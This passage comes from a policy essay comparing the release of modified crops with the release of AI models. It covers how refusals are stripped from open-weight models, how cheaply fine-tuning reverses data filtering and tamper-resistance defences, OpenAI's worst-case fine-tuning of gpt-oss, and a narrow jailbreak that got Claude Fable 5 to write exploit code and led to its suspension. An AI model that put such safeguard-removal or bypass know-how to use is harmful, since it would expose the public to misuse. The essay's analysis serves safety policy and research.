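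Field trials also predict the effects of wider release better than vetted access does. Insects and weather act the same whether or not a trial is under way, so what happens on the plot is a reasonable guide to what will happen on farms. An AI developer chooses vetted partners for being trustworthy, so their behavior is a poor guide to the public's. If a hundred banks and software companies use a model for six months without incident, the developer has learned a lot about reliability but little about misuse. To learn about misuse, it has to pay people to attack the model.

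Crops often survive poorly in the wild. StarLink depended on farmers planting it, and it declined quickly when they stopped. A model file needs only storage, and someone can run it years later on any suitable hardware. StarLink's decline therefore does not indicate how quickly a withdrawn model would disappear.

Models are easier to manage than organisms in one respect, because a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas maize pollen can reach a neighbour's field and grain can mix in a silo without anyone intending it. Most people who run a withdrawn model would do so by choice, and the law can address them directly. The exceptions are people who don't know which model is inside a product they use, and AI agents that copy a model themselves.

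Organisms and models are both hard to take back after release. Removing StarLink took more than seven years, even with a cheap test, a single seed company, a new crop every year and buyers who did not want it. An open-weight model has none of these advantages except, usually, a single original developer. An authority's power to suspend sales is therefore much less useful after an open release than it was for StarLink.

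### Whether release law blocked useful crops

Many farmers, plant breeders and politicians think European release law stopped useful crops on weak evidence of harm. Jessica Polfjärd, who led Parliament's work on the new plant law, said farmers had long wanted new genomic techniques to grow hardier crops with fewer pesticides, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). Outside the EU, low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize are already on sale or close to it.

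The American failures give this objection some support. According to SeedQuest's *U.S. GAO report on GM crops* (2008), Congress's auditors counted six known releases of modified crops into food or feed supplies, or into crops meant for them, and found no evidence that any had affected human health. Most of the known damage from StarLink and LLRICE 601 was commercial. Prices fell because buyers and governments rejected the crops, so a critic could argue that strict rules caused much of the loss they were meant to prevent.

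A defender of the law can reply that nobody knew this in advance. EPA's scientific advisers could not identify a level of Cry9C that was certain to be harmless, and the finding that exposure was very low came from years of testing and removal. Requiring evidence first makes sense when a release is hard to reverse. The law can also loosen as evidence accumulates. The 2001 directive allowed simpler procedures for field trials of familiar organisms, and the 2026 law relaxes requirements further for plants that resemble conventional ones.

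This reply is a better defence of the steps than of how the EU has applied them. By the time the new plant rules take effect, in 2028 at the earliest, the EU will have spent 27 years under a directive that treats small and large genetic changes much alike. A similar delay would be far worse in AI, where a leading model can be outdated within a year. An AI law that copied the two-consent procedure would need shorter deadlines and a quick way to exempt models that turn out to be harmless.

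The StarLink and LLRICE 601 cases also support a consent requirement more strongly for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models than for hosting them. If an authority wrongly lets a developer offer a hosted model, it can order the developer to withdraw it, and the main loss is any harm done in the meantime. Such an order would not work after an open release, so the authority needs the evidence beforehand.

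## Open-weight models and the removal of safeguards

Safety evidence for an open-weight release has to cover altered versions of the model as well as the one the developer tested, because anyone can download the weights, change them and share the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also cannot regain control of the weights after releasing them.

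### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. If the collection includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compared fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Someone who removes refusals therefore doesn't need to know any virology or teach the model any. Users can weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless material. Developers have also tried to delete knowledge from finished models, a technique called unlearning, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that a few steps of hostile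 fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods.

Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task when AISI tested its hacking ability, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

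### How many altered models there are

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, published tests of how easy it is to remove refusals. Reporters used a free tool to strip the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialised hardware, according to The Insider. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote descriptions of child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card details.

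The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that these had been downloaded over 13 million times. The figures are his own, and there are probably far fewer users than downloads, since one person can download many models or the same model repeatedly.

NPR reported at the end of May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Abliteration is one way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that models altered this way outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face. A later search for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight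 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Counting by label misses altered models that people keep private or label differently. It may also count one model several times if people upload it in different formats. The tenfold growth is therefore more informative than either total.

None of these counts measures harm, and the evidence on use is mostly anecdotal because the models run on private computers that nobody monitors. NPR's examples include people on X who made pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's tool to another user who wanted to make scam calls. Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating attacks for police training.

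### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights from the start, so that it isn't there to use if someone removes the model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and from AISI, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word).

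The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list taken from papers on biology relevant to weapons. This flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In the milder version, they ran flagged documents from the last stage of training through a small classifier and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

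The filtered models lost the knowledge without becoming noticeably worse at anything else. On questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

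An attack of 10,000 steps is still cheap. Four of these runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 8.5 chip-hours each, which comes to about $43 per run at $5 per chip-hour. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) round this up and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This goes further than O'Brien and colleagues, who described the models as resisting attacks of that length, not as having regained the filtered knowledge by the end. But they agree that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little.

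The researchers expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. The collection they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need expert help to assemble it.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models could answer the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as might happen if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. Filtering seems to work for specialised facts but not for behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can produce without rare knowledge.

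Researchers have since repeated the approach in other settings. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models, although these are far larger than those in the experiment.

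Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. Developers usually release such models openly. The researchers trained versions without viral proteins, and again the loss of ability grew with the size of the model. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of it. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) and cost $47 to $79. By a common rule of thumb, the original training took about

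6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs,

so undoing the filter took less than half a percent of that. The sequences came from a public database, so the shortage of data that might protect a language model would not protect this one.

In a further experiment, Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) added active suppression to filtering by interrupting training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. For their smallest model, suppression increased the amount only threefold. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 300 research articles, which would not delay a determined attacker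 for long.

The gap between 100,000 tokens and O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million probably arises partly because the researchers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked difficult factual questions. A developer that reports how much training its filter withstands should therefore say which abilities it tested.

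### Training a model to resist alteration

Other methods try to make a model hard to fine-tune for harm even if it has the relevant knowledge. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen of them. Twelve aim to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. The other three aim to ruin the model's general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm, so that the attacker gets a useless model.

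Several of these methods simulate an attack during training. In simplified form, the developer adjusts the weights to minimise

ordinary training loss + λ × penalty measured after a simulated attack,

where loss is a measure of the model's errors and λ sets how much the developer cares about the attack. For example, the penalty might be high if the model has stopped refusing harmful requests by the end of the simulation. If the simulation lasts 50 steps, however, the formula includes no condition on what the model does after 51. The developer has to choose the length before release, and the attacker can train for longer afterwards.

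Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, in 72 runs. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, going through the set three times. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Even a tiny increase counted, but the average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended up within 0.013 of the undefended version on that scale.

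Some defences partly succeeded. One kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model, but not on the others. In several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is roughly what some of the defences are designed to achieve. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack, also reports that current defences mostly fail. These methods can make an attack slower or more awkward, but developers shouldn't rely on them when deciding whether to publish a model that would be dangerous without safeguards.

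### Testing the worst case before release

The worst-case scenario for an open release, equivalent to EPA's worst-case chlorine leak, is that someone removes the safeguards and fine-tunes the model for harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing for this scenario a necessary step before release.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do by training them further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which focused on the larger model. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Playing the attacker, they first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, which did not harm its other abilities.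 They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of four internal tests, and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" threshold. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, this version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking version barely improved, and failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

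The study also provides some evidence about partial filtering. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability and no such cut. Halving the material seems to achieve much less than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated the worst case. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not add back the documents that had been filtered out. Their hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker who is better prepared, or who uses methods invented after the release, might elicit more dangerous capabilities from the same weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate the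 worst case rigorously.

OpenAI also chose the attacker, the tests and the passing grade itself, but it did at least publish the results. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss rested partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what people can already do:

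marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and they judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. Their comparison was cautious in one respect, because they fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, for harm. Similar training would probably have raised the other models' scores and narrowed the gap.

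Marginal risk can stay small while the total danger grows. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. If each new model is three points better than the last, every release passes, but after ten releases the best open-weight model is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. In August 2025, the best open and closed models were already within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one of its biology tests, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

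The result also depends on what counts as already available. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. Few attackers would do that well, and OpenAI can ban those it catches. Publishing an equally capable model adds little risk if safeguards on hosted models are weak, but if they are strong, the open release may be the first time most attackers can use the ability. Better safeguards on hosted models therefore increase the marginal risk of the next open release.

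Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI measured this lag in hacking by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model of similar ability.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
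| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Main long simulated attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This estimate describes the best open-weight model on each test, as V4-Pro's result on the long attack shows. AISI has less confidence in the results on long attacks because it has fewer of these tests and they include no active defenders. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

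The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to estimate that open-weight models lag four to eight months behind closed models in general abilities. The Singapore Consensus puts the lag at only several months, citing a 2025 analysis by Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI. The lag may differ widely between subjects, so a general figure is a poor guide to how long defenders have in any one subject.

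Hacking ability rose sharply in April 2026 with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the 4-to-7-month lag held, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict this. Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models in the joint British and American test but was well behind the leading American models. K3's result doesn't show that the lag has grown, because K3 came out only about three months after the April models.

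### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. According to CBS News, they acknowledged the risks but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders abilities comparable to attackers'.

The best example of defensive use is Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach. Safeguards on hosted models blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model, which it could run immediately on its own computers. A developer could instead give verified defenders a hosted version with fewer safeguards, but the victim would need to have arranged this before the attack, and the provider could still withdraw access or make a mistake.

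AISI lists less prominent benefits of open weights, which let users keep their data private, adapt a model to a specialised task and rely on it not to change. Safety researchers also need access to weights. Zloczower and colleagues could not have carried out their 72 attacks through a hosted service that controls the training. But the models they used had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their work better supports publishing small models than publishing the most capable ones.

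The argument that open weights help people fix weaknesses is less convincing. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, most users install the repaired version, but a person who misuses an open-weight model has a reason to keep the old one. Attackers may also study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In reply to the companies' letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. This was his judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Several of the signatories publish open models or sell the chips that run them.

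*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a different objection to restrictions, which is that researchers have also removed safeguards from a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its fine-tuning service. This is a good reason to supervise such services but a weaker reason to publish weights, because a host can still shut down the altered model.

Weidmann objects to safeguards themselves. He told NPR that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. His concern about who decides applies more to ordinary refusals on politics or sex than to refusals to explain how to make a pathogen, since few people want those instructions to be freely available.

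Critics of regulation argue that testing open-weight models is pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that this is no reason to leave safeguards out, and that a government could ban models that fail a review. Most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which governments can regulate. He compares this to gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is weaker for a model that is already public, because seizing one copy leaves the others in use. A ban would therefore work much better if the review came before release.

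Petropoulos and colleagues propose common thresholds for releasing model weights. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers might share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes. Such restrictions can fail quickly, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA showed. The thresholds would also have to account for how well prepared defenders are, because publishing a model that can exploit a known software flaw is more dangerous before most organisations have fixed the flaw than afterwards.

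## Post-market surveillance, withdrawal and recall

Some dangers become apparent only after release, even when the review beforehand was careful. Laws on cars, medical devices and consumer goods therefore require makers to keep collecting evidence about their products after selling them and to act on it, a duty called post-market surveillance. A maker can respond with a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which retrieves, disables or repairs units that users already have.

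### From a complaint to a repair

The cycle starts with reports from manufacturers. American carmakers regularly send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. If a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, its maker normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration.

Someone then has to detect a signal, which is a pattern that chance doesn't explain well. Suppose an airbag normally bursts once in every million crashes in which it inflates. Among 10,000 such crashes, the maker should expect 0.01 bursts, so even three bursts are a strong signal. The maker can only calculate this if it knows the number of uses as well as the number of failures.

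The maker next investigates the cause and works out which units share it. A carmaker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. It finds the owners through vehicle identification numbers and state registration records, writes to them, and reports how many vehicles it has repaired.

Recall completion depends heavily on whether the maker can trace the units. NHTSA said in 2015 that about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired. In 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that recalls of consumer goods corrected about 65% of units overall, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. Shops can return unsold stock, but makers rarely know who bought a product such as a toaster. The 6% may be too low, because some people throw cheap products away without telling anyone. GAO found in 2011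 that, in many high-risk recalls of medical devices, firms could not correct or remove every device, partly because they could not locate them all.

These steps are easier for a hosted AI model than for a car, and much harder for an open-weight model.

| Step | Car | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Complaints, crashes, warranty claims | Usage logs, user reports, outside research | User reports, outside research |
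| Detect a signal | Compare failures with cars in use | Compare misuse with total requests | Nobody knows the total use |
| Investigate | Examine failed parts | Repeat the requests | Test the original, which may differ from altered copies |
| Correct | Replace the part | Change the model or its safeguards | Offer a new version |
| Trace units | Registration records | Unnecessary | Mostly impossible |
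| Measure completion | Count repairs | Check that the servers refuse requests | Nobody knows how many copies exist |

### Takata's airbags

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese company Takata shows how long the last steps can take. An airbag fills with gas when a part called the inflator burns a propellant. Takata's propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which could break down after years of heat and humidity. The propellant then burned too fast and burst the inflator's metal casing, firing fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed at least 28 deaths in the United States.

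Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars over Takata's airbags in November 2008. The American recalls grew to about 67 million airbags in cars from 19 carmakers. Takata had obscured the evidence, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

Replacement parts ran short, so NHTSA ranked vehicles by risk and gave high priority to older cars in hot, humid places. Some owners got a new inflator of the same type as a temporary fix and had to come back later for another. In November 2017, nine years after Honda's first recall, an independent monitor reported that carmakers had replaced fewer than half of the airbags then under recall.

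The most dangerous group consisted of Honda and Acura cars from 2001 to 2003, which Honda had recalled between 2008 and 2011. NHTSA said in June 2016 that some of their inflators had as much as a 50% chance of rupturing in a crash. About 313,000 of these cars were still unrepaired, which was less than 30% of the group, so the whole group contained at least

313,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.04 million cars.

By February 2023, about 8,200 of the cars remained unrepaired, less than 1% of the group, and NHTSA and Honda told their owners not to drive them. Reaching that level took more than 11 years from the last of these recalls, and some of the other cars had probably been scrapped rather than repaired.

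The recall was useful long before it was nearly complete. Each replacement inflator made one car safer even if other cars were not repaired, and car owners could not make more defective inflators.

### Why removing 99% of copies is not enough

Suppose 1,000 cars have equally dangerous airbags and a recall removes 99% of the airbags. Ten dangerous airbags remain, so the danger falls by about 99%.

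Now suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and the authorities remove each copy with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. On average, ten copies survive here too, but anyone with one of them can supply everybody who lost theirs. To rule this out, the authorities have to remove every copy, and the chance that they succeed is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

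Even to have a 50% chance of removing all 1,000 copies, they would need to remove each with a probability of about 99.93%.

The assumption of independence leaves out links between copies. If one cloud company stores many of them, it can delete them together. In the extreme case, a single decision removes either all 1,000 copies or none. Each copy still has a 99% chance of removal, but the chance that none survives rises to 99%.

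The illustration gives every copy the same chance of removal, which ignores differences between the people who hold them. If 999 people always comply and one person hides a copy, the recall removes 99.9% of copies but has no chance of removing them all. The person most determined to misuse the model is likely to be the one who hides it. The illustration also fixes the number of copies at 1,000, but people could make more during the recall, and news of it might prompt others to download the model while they still can.

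Removing every copy of a model is hard, but an incomplete recall can still do some good. A copy on a forgotten drive harms nobody, and removing the model from the main download sites might stop casual misuse.

### The EU's monitoring duties and recall power

Signatories to the EU AI Act's Code of Practice commit to monitoring their models after release to check whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, setting up anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and code repositories, and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. After a serious incident, the first report to the EU's AI Office is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

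A developer has complete usage logs only for the models it hosts. For open-weight models, it has to rely on public evidence, such as counts of altered versions on Hugging Face.

Logs are more informative, but keeping them can hurt a developer's relationship with its customers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had hurt its relationship with customers.

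Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

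The Act defines recall of an AI system as having it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and has no separate definition for a model. A provider can disable a model it hosts but not the copies that others have downloaded, however large the fine. Article 93 is therefore mostly a power of withdrawal for open-weight models, and even withdrawal is incomplete because other people can keep supplying the file.

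### Smaller corrections than a shutdown

A developer that hosts its model has less drastic options than switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort them into five categories:

1. restricting particular users, or allowing only approved ones
2. limiting how often people can use the model
3. removing abilities or features, for example by filtering answers or stopping customers from fine-tuning the model
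4. prohibiting certain uses, such as those where a failure could cost lives
5. shutting the model down, which can range from taking it off the market to destroying it

A developer can combine these corrections. In one of the paper's imagined cases, a company raises the hourly limit on customer requests. This makes it practical to run agents built on the model without interruption, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions, it raises the limit again.

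Most of the work comes before an incident, when a developer has to decide what evidence would trigger each correction, who can order it, and which system customers would use instead. O'Brien, Ee and Williams also recommend contracts that let the developer restrict access. They suggest making some corrections automatic, since an automated system can do harm faster than people can meet to discuss it.

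The proposal explicitly excludes openly released models, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented withdrawal of a frontier model began three days after its launch. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, AISI and private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

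Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of Amazon's report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

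CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, including for Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s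 return* (2026).

### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic considered the bypass minor from the start. It said in a June 12 statement that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Its later tests supported this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including much less capable ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them.

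The administration said less in public. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared jailbreaks would give users access to hacking abilities Anthropic had described as dangerous, and that Amazon's report convinced them this would happen soon. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but the quoted post does not describe the danger.

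The disagreement is partly about what the bypass showed. Anthropic assessed what Amazon's technique had achieved, while officials apparently treated it as a sign of what someone might achieve next. Similarly, a carmaker could treat three burst airbags as three failures, while a regulator treats them as a sign that more may burst.

Anthropic makes the stronger case about what the technique achieved. If weaker models could do the same work, suspending Fable 5 removed very little danger. Anthropic was testing its own product, but CyberScoop also reported that the abilities described in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

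It is harder to judge what might have come next. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the technique had only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. This is plausible, but outsiders would need to attack the classifiers to check it. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

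Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new frontier releases would stop. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but objected to the procedure and called for a transparent process set out in law. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, similarly criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

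### What the suspension proves about hosted models

When Anthropic closed access on its servers, it stopped new supply and disabled the model for existing users, which amounted to a withdrawal and a recall at once. It did not have to find its users, write to them or wait for parts. By the evening of June 13, Bloomberg was reporting that both models were off for all customers. Restoring access was almost as simple, although Anthropic had to re-enable Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services after restoring it on its own servers.

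The order restricted access by foreigners, but Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign, so it shut down access globally. A developer that wants to restrict only some users has to know the relevant facts about them beforehand, which means collecting more personal information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

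The case is weaker evidence that developers will withdraw a dangerous model voluntarily, because Anthropic acted under a legal order it thought was mistaken. Anthropic also couldn't take back anything users had obtained from Fable 5 during the three days before the shutdown.

It provides no evidence that anyone could recall a downloaded model, because Anthropic had never published the weights. If the company had published them on June 9, an order on June 12 would have come too late for every copy people had already downloaded.

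### American bills for suspending models

Six weeks after the Fable order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill with a dedicated procedure for such cases. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This requires a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with making a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available.

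The procedure would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must justify the order there and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
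4. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington.

Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. The Fable suspension lasted 19 days, so Anthropic would probably have been unable to challenge it in court under this procedure either. But the order would have had to describe the risk and state the conditions for ending the suspension. Amazon's report would have been weak grounds for an order if other public models could do the same things.

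An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or channels, or only while a model lacks specified safeguards, which would allow corrections much like those O'Brien, Ee and Williams propose. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

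The bill covers altered copies more explicitly than Article 93 does. By default, an order applies to fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights would probably not be bound, even though the order covered their model. Those bound would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison for deliberate violations.

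The procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, might argue that this limit did not apply.

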